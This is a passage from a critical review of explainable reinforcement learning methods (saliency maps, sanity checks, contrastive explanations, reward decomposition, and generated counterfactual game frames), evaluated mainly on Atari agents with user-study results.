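
The map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle among other objects, but it couldn't distinguish an agent that tracks the ball from one that tracks the opponent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that changing the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. They built more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In one Pong variation, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. They then tested agents and people on one variation of each of 15 games, and most of these variations were chosen to make the game easier. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents got worse on most of them.

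"The only way" is too strong, because Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut using a second kind of agent, whose decisions people can read. A drop in score shows that the change mattered to the agent, but a change to a game's rules can matter for several reasons.

The maps did better in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which averages maps over 50 screens and adds up the saliency that falls on each object. In Breakout, about 60 per cent of it fell on the bricks for DQN and for QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns. The share was about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, although their scores were similar to QR-DQN's. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO played as well as before. Recolouring the wall above the bricks and the displayed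 score, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

This is good evidence that the averaged maps contained accurate information about what the agents relied on. Three other saliency methods gave the same result for the bricks. In a modified Pong with two balls, agents also mostly went for the ball that received more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. However, the claims were only that an agent depends heavily on the bricks, or on one ball more than the other. The method needs a list of objects in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that it may obscure relations such as distances and speeds. In Pong, the important fact was a relation, namely that one paddle follows the ball.

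### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the saliency map changes. The test does not require anyone to interpret the map. What a network has learned is in its weights, so if the map stays much the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. The paper gives the example of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes the map.

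In the layer-by-layer version, a program randomises the output layer, makes a new map and measures how similar it is to the original. It then also randomises the next layer down and compares again, continuing until no trained layer remains. The similarity should fall sharply.

Huber and colleagues applied this test to DQNs trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that alter the picture: occlusion sensitivity, SARFA, RISE, LIME and Greydanus and colleagues' blur method (which Huber and colleagues call Noise Sensitivity). Most of the maps changed as they should. LIME scored badly on one of three similarity measures, probably because that measure compares edges and LIME divides the screen into the same patches whatever the network's weights are.

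Noise Sensitivity had a more serious fault. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, although that layer most directly affects which action the agent takes. To find the cause, they changed one part of the method at a time. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. But the maps depended strongly on the output layer once the method counted only the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion sensitivity does, instead of the squared changes for all the actions.

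The formula for the original score suggests why. The score is ½‖Wh‖², where h is the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer and W is the output layer's weights. If W is random, the score is on average proportional to ‖h‖², so a blur that strongly changes the hidden layer gets a high score regardless of how the output layer uses that change.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises the randomisation test. Maps of pure noise score very well on it, because two unrelated noise pictures do not resemble each other. A good map also should not change completely. If the lower layers ignore a region of the picture, so does the whole network, and the region should stay dark however random the upper layers become. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, one variant of the gradient map did poorly on the randomisation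 test but beat plain gradients in tests that covered up parts of the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result also depends on the task and the data.

Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that do not work at all, not to rank the rest, which seems right given these objections. The case against the original Noise Sensitivity score is still fairly strong, because the repaired version blurs the same circles and differs only in its formula.

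### Uncovering the screen a few pixels at a time

A map can depend on the weights and still highlight pixels that the agent does not rely on. To test for this, Huber and colleagues used an insertion curve. They hid the whole screen and then uncovered 84 of its 7,056 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. At each step they fed the partly hidden screen to the agent and recorded its output for the action it had chosen on the full screen. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the agent relies on, the output rises early and the area under the curve is large. They rejected the reverse procedure, which hides the top pixels first, because they considered it too similar to how these methods make their maps.

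The researchers computed one curve for the Q-value and another for the advantage, to separate what affects the value of the situation from what affects the choice of action. The displayed score, for example, is a good sign of how well a game is going but rarely a reason to choose one action over another. None of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the score, while the other methods' maps regularly did.

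The researchers also hid the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise. The table shows how much this choice affected the results for Ms. Pac-Man. Each figure is an average over 1,000 states, and higher is better. The last row is for maps made of random numbers.

| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
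| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion maps made with black squares score almost six times as high as a random map on Q-values with a black screen, but lower than a random map with a noisy screen. Occlusion with grey squares gives the opposite result.

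Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA worked best for the advantage, while occlusion sensitivity and RISE were better suited to the value of the state. SARFA had the highest advantage score on a black screen in three of the four games, which fits its purpose of isolating the choice of action. The exception was Breakout, where LIME did best on most measures. RISE came closest to doing well in every condition, but it was considerably worse than a method whose settings suited the test. When noise hid the screen in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored better on the advantage than all the methods in the main comparison. The results also varied greatly from state to state, often by more than the average.

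The way of hiding pixels matters so much because a map and its test can both hide them the same way. Occlusion with black squares finds the pixels whose blackening hurts the output most, and a test that starts from a black screen and restores those pixels measures nearly the same thing. A high score therefore shows that the map predicts the effect of blackening, but the agent's input may not vary that way in real play. The researchers had chosen each method's settings from 4,918 combinations by their insertion scores on a small set of states, so even settings selected for success in both conditions did not achieve it.

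Atrey and colleagues' objection to altered pictures applies here too. A completely hidden screen is further from anything in the game than a blurred ball, and some of the agents gave it a higher value than the real screen. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide which kinds of alteration are meaningful for their application, then choose a method to match.

### A benchmark in which gradients won

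All five methods in that comparison alter the picture and measure how the output changes. *XRL-Bench* also covers methods that use gradients. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference picture to the real one, while DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internal calculations to approximate Shapley values. The benchmark compares these three with SARFA and the blur method on DQNs for Breakout and Pong.

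The main test sets pixels to zero and measures how often the agent still chooses the same action. Masking the pixels a map ranks as important should change many decisions, and masking the unimportant ones should change few. The table gives the share of decisions that stayed the same, averaged over different amounts of masking.

| Method | Breakout, important pixels masked (lower is better) | Breakout, unimportant pixels masked (higher is better) | Pong, important pixels masked (lower is better) | Pong, unimportant pixels masked (higher is better) |
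|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 0.111 | 0.160 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 0.128 | 0.169 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| Blur method | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.148 | 0.150 |

In Breakout, the gradient methods were much better at identifying pixels the agent didn't need. Their maps are often harder to read than blur maps, so evidently a map can be easy to read without accurately showing what the agent relies on.

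The Pong results are odd because the agent made the same decision at most 17 per cent of the time even when only the unimportant pixels were masked. Choosing at random among the game's six commands would match the earlier decision about as often. Masking any pixels may have confused this agent, regardless of their importance. Some of the changed decisions also may not have mattered, because several of the six commands have the same effect in Pong, as Delfosse and colleagues note.

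*XRL-Bench* also adds a small amount of random noise to the important pixels and measures how much the output changes. This test favours gradient methods, because gradients describe the response to small changes. These methods clearly did best in Breakout, but in Pong, SARFA and the blur method did better than DeepSHAP and integrated gradients.

The paper concludes that gradient methods have significantly higher fidelity than methods that alter the picture. This conclusion is reasonable for the Breakout agent and masking method it used, but the benchmark does not separate the value of the state from the value of the action, which SARFA did well in Huber and colleagues' tests. The benchmark also fills masked areas only with zeros, so the objection to tests that use only black screens applies here too.

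### Equal scores for different explanations

A fidelity score might not be enough to choose between two saliency maps. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Three gradient-based methods ranked the stops by importance for each decision, and the researchers perturbed the top-ranked ones. Perturbing only the stop that the plain gradient ranked first changed the decision about half the time. The rates for the three methods differed by at most 0.02, yet the methods disagreed about which group of inputs mattered most.

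The same study randomised its networks' weights. For one design, perturbing the top-ranked stop changed the decision only about 1.7 times as often in the trained network as in the randomised one. The researchers conclude that part of that network's saliency comes from its architecture rather than training, which the fidelity score alone would not have shown.

Most of these tests also cover only a single decision, although an agent's actions affect its next input. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) accounts for this in robot policies that receive images and instructions. It divides the robot's input into blocks, removes the blocks that a method ranks highest, and reruns the whole task from the same starting point to check whether the robot still succeeds.

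Rankings made by replaying the task scored 0.81 in this test, and rankings based on the immediate change in the robot's action scored 0.67. In the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked blocks, the scores were 0.10 and 0.03, since it is much harder to find everything a policy needs than to find something it cannot do without. The robots mostly failed with so little information, whichever method chose it, so the researchers use these scores only to compare methods.

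### A machine whose workings are known

All these scores are substitutes for comparing a map directly with the mechanism it is supposed to describe, because nobody knows the mechanism of a trained network well enough to do that. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) made such a comparison possible for the Atari console, rather than for a trained network, by rebuilding the console as two programs through which gradients can pass. Both programs match a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games tested.

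The difficulty is that a computer works in whole steps. A bit is 0 or 1, so the gradient of most operations is zero or undefined. For an all-or-nothing operation, such as a jump to another instruction, the programs calculate both the exact result (hard) and a smooth approximation (soft), and combine them as

result = soft + stop(hard − soft),

where the gradient calculation treats everything inside stop( ) as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the result, so the console behaves exactly as it should, while the gradient comes from the smooth approximation.

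Maier and colleagues tried this on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon from side to side. The plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index. A saliency map made from it would be blank, as if the joystick had no effect. When they added a smooth interpolation between neighbouring positions, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Working backwards from "move the cannon right" gave +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left and 0 for up and down, which is correct given the console's wiring.

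The example shows that a standard calculation can completely miss a real cause. The researchers could repair the calculation because they knew the wiring and could see where the gradient disappeared. They do not rank explanation methods, and they state that their gradients explain the console, which turns joystick commands into pictures, and not a policy. How an agent chooses joystick commands from those pictures remains unknown. Researchers can plant a cue, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels, so that they know one thing a trained agent has reason to use, but they still do not know what else it uses.

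## Why did the agent choose this action rather than another?

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man turns right at the junction, towards the energy pill. An object saliency map for that move marks the pill but not the three dots on the left, so it doesn't help somebody who expected her to go left for the dots and wants to know why she didn't. A *contrastive explanation* does, because it explains why the agent took one action, the *fact*, rather than another, the *foil*.

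People often ask why an agent did something without naming the foil, the alternative they have in mind. The psychologist Denis Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". "Why did the car take road A?" usually means "rather than some other road", and if the other road is slower, the answer is that road A saves time. Tim Miller's survey of social-science research on explanation brought this idea into the field. According to the summary in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), a contrastive answer can be shorter than a complete list of causes, but it makes sense only if the fact and the foil have a lot in common.

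Most methods compare what the two actions lead to. Saulières counted 16 works that explain actions by the states they are expected to produce and 10 that explain them by expected rewards. (Others, such as *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), answer "why" and "why not" questions from a causal graph.)

### Following the foil into the future

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses a small grid in which an agent must reach a far corner while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

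To express the answer in words, the method first uses trained classifiers to turn the agent's coordinates and surroundings into concepts such as "next to the forest". Other classifiers predict outcomes such as "in a trap", which the designers label as good or bad.

It then builds a policy that follows the user's suggestion. If Q_t holds the agent's learned values, the foil policy uses

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a),

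where Q_I adds enough value to the suggested actions to make them rank first. The addition shrinks with the distance d from the current state by a factor of exp(−(d/σ)²), which is 0.37 at a distance of σ and almost zero at 3σ. The simulated agent therefore takes the user's route for a while and gradually returns to its own policy. (The printed formula for the extra reward subtracts the fact's reward from the foil's. That would penalise a foil with a lower reward, so the subtraction presumably should go the other way.)

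Finally, a model of the environment simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, taking the most probable next state each time. The program translates both paths into concepts and reports the consequences found on only one. At the junction, it would report "eats an energy pill" for the path to the right, and it would omit "stays clear of ghosts" if that were true of both paths.

In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of ready-made explanations for the grid and chose the one they felt better helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and wanted plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best single move was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The study recorded preferences but did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding of the agent.

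Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that when the environment involves chance, the most likely path can leave out much of what might happen. If the most likely result of each step has a probability of 0.7, for example, the most likely ten-step path occurs less than 3 per cent of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned model of the environment, so Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues overstate their second objection, that the method needs a fully known one. But small errors in a learned model do accumulate over a long simulation.

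*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which shows the user a video of an alternative action's outcome and uses neither concepts nor a learned model. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps in the real simulator. In the video, a red rectangle follows the alternative path as it diverges from the real agent's.

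Both paths show what the agent would really do, at least after the forced move. But one forced move may change very little. When Amitai and colleagues picked states with a large gap between the Q-values of different actions, the agent tended to return to its original path immediately, and the two paths looked almost identical. So they instead picked states where the agent's value estimates at the ends of the two paths differed most. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work.

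### One Q-value for each kind of reward

A video shows where each action leads, but the viewer has to guess which consequences mattered. *Reward decomposition* shows this by giving the agent a separate Q-value for each source of reward. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used named reward types to explain programs that learn some of their own choices. The same group extended the idea in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019).

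The agent's total is the sum of the parts,

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where c runs over the sources of reward, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. Suppose that an agent at another junction in Ms. Pac-Man earns rewards for dots and pills and a penalty for losing a life, and its estimates are as follows.

| Source of reward | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 8 | 3 | +5 |
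| Pills | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Survival | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The agent goes left. The last column, without the total, is the *reward difference explanation*. It shows that going left is better for dots and slightly safer, but worse for pills. Anything the two actions have in common cancels out.

Such a list becomes hard to read with a dozen sources of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the disadvantages add up to 4 and the dots alone contribute 5, so the positive part contains only the dots. The agent would go left even without the small gain in survival.

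The negative part shows why every advantage in the positive part is needed. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds v, the total of the positive part without its smallest advantage. In the example, v is 5 − 5 = 0, so the negative part is the pills. The whole explanation is that she goes left for the dots, despite the pills.

The explanation omits more when the list of differences is longer. If the differences are +6, +5, +1, −7 and −2, the disadvantages total 9, and both the +6 and the +5 are needed to outweigh them. Then v is 11 − 5 = 6. The disadvantage of 7 is enough to exceed v, so the explanation leaves out the +1 and the −2. If one action is better in every respect, both parts are empty.

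### Accurate reasons and wrong forecasts

There is good reason to think these numbers are faithful, because they are the agent's own quantities and their sum determines what it does. A saliency map or a separately trained explainer estimates what matters from outside the agent. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each part by an adjustable weight, so designers can change the agent's behaviour after training. In the example above, halving the weight on dots would change the difference between left and right to 2.5 − 4 + 1 = −0.5, and the agent would go right. But the parts were learned for an agent that used the old weights, so they may no longer predict the rewards the reweighted agent will receive.

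Even without any reweighting, the parts can be bad forecasts, and the way the agent learns them matters. An earlier method called HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture) updates each part towards

r_c + γ max_a′ Q_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from source c, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Each part thus assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that source. The forecast for dots assumes that she will chase dots, and the forecast for pills assumes that she will chase pills, although she can't do both.

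Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state, s′, and then update every part towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), so that all the parts describe the same future. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores its estimates in a table, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

They compared the methods in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate the true values. Their own method's estimates became almost exact, while HRA's were far off. In the square directly below a treasure chest, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the game ended, and its separate Q-values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the game. For any other move, the Q-value for gold included gold the agent could still collect, and the Q-value for treasure included the treasure, as if the agent would take it later.

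So the bars for the HRA agent correctly explained its choice but wrongly predicted its rewards. The new method's accurate results come from Cliffworld, an easy case because the network had a separate weight for each position and action, making it effectively a table. DQN's tendency to overestimate its returns also remains a risk, since splitting a Q-value into parts does not by itself correct it.

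The parts can still show faults that a single total hides. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, designers add small rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad to help the agent learn. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these extra rewards determined almost all of their agent's choices, even close to the pad, and that the penalty for crashing had little effect. In an HRA agent, they also found large positive values for the speed penalty, which can never be positive. They traced the error to the training algorithm, which had produced small positive estimates early on and then amplified them. The researchers had built these agents themselves, so the cases show what experts can find, but not what other users would understand.

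A Q-value also conceals when the rewards arrive. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore split it by time, using

Q(s, a) = Σ_h γ^h O_h(s, a),

where O_h is the average outcome h steps after the action. At the original junction, going left gives 10, 10 and 10 points over the three moves, and going right gives 0, 0 and 50. Comparing the two lists shows that the agent gives up three small early rewards for a large late one. The outcome can also be a single kind of reward or the probability of an event, such as losing a life.

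In practice the list has to stop after some number of steps, H. If outcomes are between −1 and 1, the part of the Q-value that comes from later steps can be as large as γ^H/(1 − γ). For a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a list of 20 steps, that is about 82 out of a possible 100, so a short list may leave out the main reason for a choice.

### Seeing the outcome and the reason together

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could work out which rewards an agent prioritised from COViz videos, reward bars or both. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway, with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes per agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. A control group saw the scenes without any explanation. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

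| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Practice may have helped in the second study, where everyone saw all three explanations and always saw the combination last, but in the first study each person saw only one kind.

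It is less clear how useful each explanation was on its own. Participants who saw only COViz or only the bars were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two rewards. The paper describes both scores as better than random, which would be true only if participants could also give a third answer, such as "no preference".

The combination helped participants most, but 26 of the 49 in the second study ranked it last, while 28 ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination "too confusing". Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the explanations.

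The bars also left out the collision penalty and showed only the three positive rewards, so when an agent swerved to avoid a crash, no bar showed why. The paper bases its network on HRA, and if the network's parts also learned by HRA's rule, they could have the fault that appeared in Cliffworld. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) checked that HRA learned about as well as an ordinary agent on the same motorway, but good driving doesn't show that the separate values are correct.

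### Explanations that name the danger

Reward decomposition requires a particular kind of agent. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) leave the agent as it is and train extra networks, called influence predictors, alongside it. There is one for each source of reward, and it learns

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_a′ U_c(s′, a′).

The formula ignores the sign of the reward, so a predictor for a flight of stairs gives high values near the stairs, just as a predictor for the goal does near the goal. When a user proposes a different action, the program simulates both paths, averages each predictor's values along each path, and puts the differences into a sentence, such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

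In the study, 81 people watched an agent cross a grid to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the way were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. They predicted whether the agent would go up or down, saw the answer with or without an explanation, then did the same with two more grids. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone's prediction was wrong and they had something to learn, and scored only the other two rounds.

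| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90.48% | 95.24% | 85.71% |
| Average Q-values of both paths | 80.95% | 80.95% | 66.67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 78.95% | 78.95% | 63.16% |
| None | 75.00% | 70.00% | 55.00% |

Experiential explanations were significantly better than no explanation. Their advantage over the Q-values and the heatmap was not significant, with only about 20 people in each group, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Much of that advantage may also come from the wording, because the experiential explanation mentioned "dangerous blue obstacles", which participants needed to know about for the next prediction, while the Q-value explanation gave two numbers such as 9.84 and 9.66.

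Influence predictors reflect the agent's decision less closely than decomposed Q-values do. Their formula uses the same maximum as HRA, which for a danger means assuming that the agent will next move towards it. The predictor therefore measures how close the stairs are rather than how likely the agent is to fall. In the grid experiment, the predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A reward ten steps away therefore keeps 90 per cent of its value in the agent's calculation but 0.1 per cent in a predictor's.

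Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested fidelity by picking the action with the most positive and least negative influence, which matched the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 83 per cent in states where at least one influence was fairly strong, and above 90 per cent where it was stronger still. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they trained 15 predictors by a different method, and the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's by about 3 per cent on average.

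The Crafter figure concerns only the value of states, so a set of predictors could match the agent's values this closely and still favour different actions. The best two actions can differ by much less than 3 per cent of the state's value, as they did in Seaquest. The Crafter experiment also had no human participants, so it is unknown whether the longer explanations that 15 predictors produce would help anyone.

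### When a contrast helps

Narayanan and colleagues tested contrast in a different form, as a way to shorten the description of a whole policy. Participants first memorised the policy of a maze player called Alice, who moves up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if blocked. They then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. Every branch of a complete tree ended in an action, while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice".

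Of 87 people, 51 passed the practice questions. They used both kinds of tree, with 4 or 5 end points in small trees and 9 or 10 in large ones. The table shows which kind was significantly better.

| Size of the trees | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | No clear difference | Complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete | Complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No clear difference | No clear difference |
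| Both large | Complete | No clear difference |

Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. Complete explanations were often preferable and never significantly worse, even when they were about twice as long. This is probably because "same as Alice" is shorter but requires the reader to recall Alice's rule and apply it to the current square. Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive explanations might work better than complete ones if the complete trees were much larger.

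This is good evidence against assuming that people will find a contrastive explanation easier, but weaker evidence against the methods that compare two actions, because the study differed from them in three ways. The trees described what a player did without giving reasons, the policies were randomly generated rules rather than trained agents, and participants had just been taught Alice's policy rather than expecting it themselves.

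*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives reasons for the actions of software agents that follow hand-written plans instead of learning from reward. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

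In an experiment with 104 usable responses, people who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who read full ones (3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for a pancake robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for a rescue drone). Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that participants preferred the full explanation in at least one scenario because the contrastive one used a poorly chosen foil (the alternative action). The robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but participants may never have expected it to toss the pancake, and the contrastive explanation left out the useful information that the pancake was ready to flip.

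Contrasting the agent's action with an alternative, called the foil, should help most when the user expected the foil and the two options have a lot in common that the explanation can leave out. Asking the user for the foil, as van der Waa and colleagues do, is safer than assuming it. COViz uses the agent's second-best action, which users may not have considered and whose Q-value may be so close to the best that there is little to explain.

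*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which it was clear what the user expected the agent to do. The agents had learned to make coffee in a fixed game world, and the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents performed badly. For each failure, a network that predicts earlier states from later ones generated a picture of the scene in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. Participants who saw these extra pictures picked the right cause from 16 combinations 64.86 per cent of the time, compared with 26.52 per cent for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots.

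That is a large gain among 70 people, and they took no longer. But the researchers had deliberately trained the agents to cope with only one arrangement of the world, so a picture of the expected scene came close to showing what had changed. The network also learns which scenes usually came before an action, and the method does not run the agent on the generated scene to check that it would take that action.

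## What change to the game screen would change the agent's action?

One way to explain an agent's choice is to keep the agent the same and change the situation. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man turns left at a junction although an energy pill lies to the right. If removing a ghost from the right-hand corridor would make her turn right, the ghost was part of the reason she turned left.

The screen without the ghost is a *counterfactual state*, a version of the original state altered so that the agent would act differently. The agent must actually choose the other action (researchers call this validity), the change must be small, and the game must be able to produce the resulting screen.

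A frame can easily meet any two of these demands and fail the third. Invisible changes to thousands of pixels can change a neural network's output, but the game would never produce such a frame, and a viewer learns nothing from it. A real frame in which the agent turned right is possible, but the dots and the other ghosts will usually differ too, so a viewer can't tell which difference mattered. A frame with one distant dot missing is similar and possible, but the agent will probably still go left.

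Atrey and colleagues altered game states by hand to test claims about saliency maps. The methods below find the alteration automatically.

### Redrawing the frame for another action

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* credits the first such method to Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic method. Most of each agent's network turns the last four frames into a list of 256 numbers, z, and the final layer turns z into a probability for each action, π(z).

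The researchers first train two more networks. An encoder E compresses the current frame s into 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Training reduces the error

‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖².

Changing the probabilities later is meant to change the picture. On its own this fails, because the 16 numbers already describe the frame well enough that the generator learns not to use the probabilities.

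They therefore remove information about the action from the encoding. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from E(s), while the encoder is trained to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The generator must then get any information in the frame related to the choice of action through π(z). The setting λ controls how strongly training enforces this. If λ is low, the altered frames barely differ from the originals, and if it is high, they become distorted.

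The last step is the search for a new action, a′. Simply setting its probability to 1 would give the generator an input unlike anything the agent produces, and the picture would suffer. Another pair of networks, E_w and D_w, therefore converts z to and from a list of 128 numbers, w, in which similar internal states of the agent lie close together. Starting from the current point w₀ = E_w(z), the program adjusts w in small steps to reduce

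‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(w), a′)).

The first term keeps w near its starting point, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The generator then produces the counterfactual state from the original encoding E(s) and the new action probabilities.

In one Space Invaders example, removing an enemy changes the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of cubes by hopping on them, the agent would have hopped up and left if the cube up and to the right had already changed colour. But one altered frame from Seaquest contains two submarines, which none of the generator's training frames did.

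The search checks that the internal state D_w(w) favours the new action, but it never gives the finished picture to the agent to see which action the agent takes.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point, so the result is hardly evidence that they look the same.

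The main study used two Space Invaders agents with similar scores. For one of them, the researchers had hidden the part of the screen containing its own ship. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning, and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. They then examined ten frames from each agent, each next to an altered frame and a coloured overlay of the differences, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

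Half of them saw generated frames. The others saw real frames. To pick each one, a program searched 25 million frames for the closest match in which the agent acted differently.

| Altered frames | Picked the flawed agent, before | Picked the flawed agent, after | Also named the flaw, before | Also named the flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Real | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

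Generated frames greatly helped people pick the flawed agent. With real frames, the share who picked it fell from 63 to 47 per cent, though the fall was not significant. One passage of the paper reports a significant improvement for this group, but the paper's own table contradicts it. Even among 25 million frames there was often no close match, so the real frames could differ from the original by many aliens or show a restarted game. The flawed agent's ship never moved in the generated frames, but it had moved in at least one of the real frames, which hid what participants needed to notice.

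This is strong evidence that the frames were useful for this task, but the conditions were favourable. Participants knew that one agent was faulty and chose the fault from four options, and several said that the chart of their answers had influenced them most. The researchers had found that a λ of 50 suited most agents, but they set it to 100 for the flawed agent to make the changes more visible. A tester who did not know which agent was flawed could not adjust λ for that agent alone.

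### Treating actions as kinds of picture

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses an idea from image programs that turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras while leaving the background alone. It sorts frames into domains by the action the agent chose, so all the "go left" frames form one domain and all the "go right" frames another. A generator then learns to translate a frame from one domain to another.

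Their system adapts StarGAN, an existing program for translating between several domains. Its generator G takes a frame and a target action, and training rewards it for three things:

- A second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish the new frame from a real one.
- The discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, assigns the new frame to the target action.
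- Translating the new frame back to the original action restores the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes.

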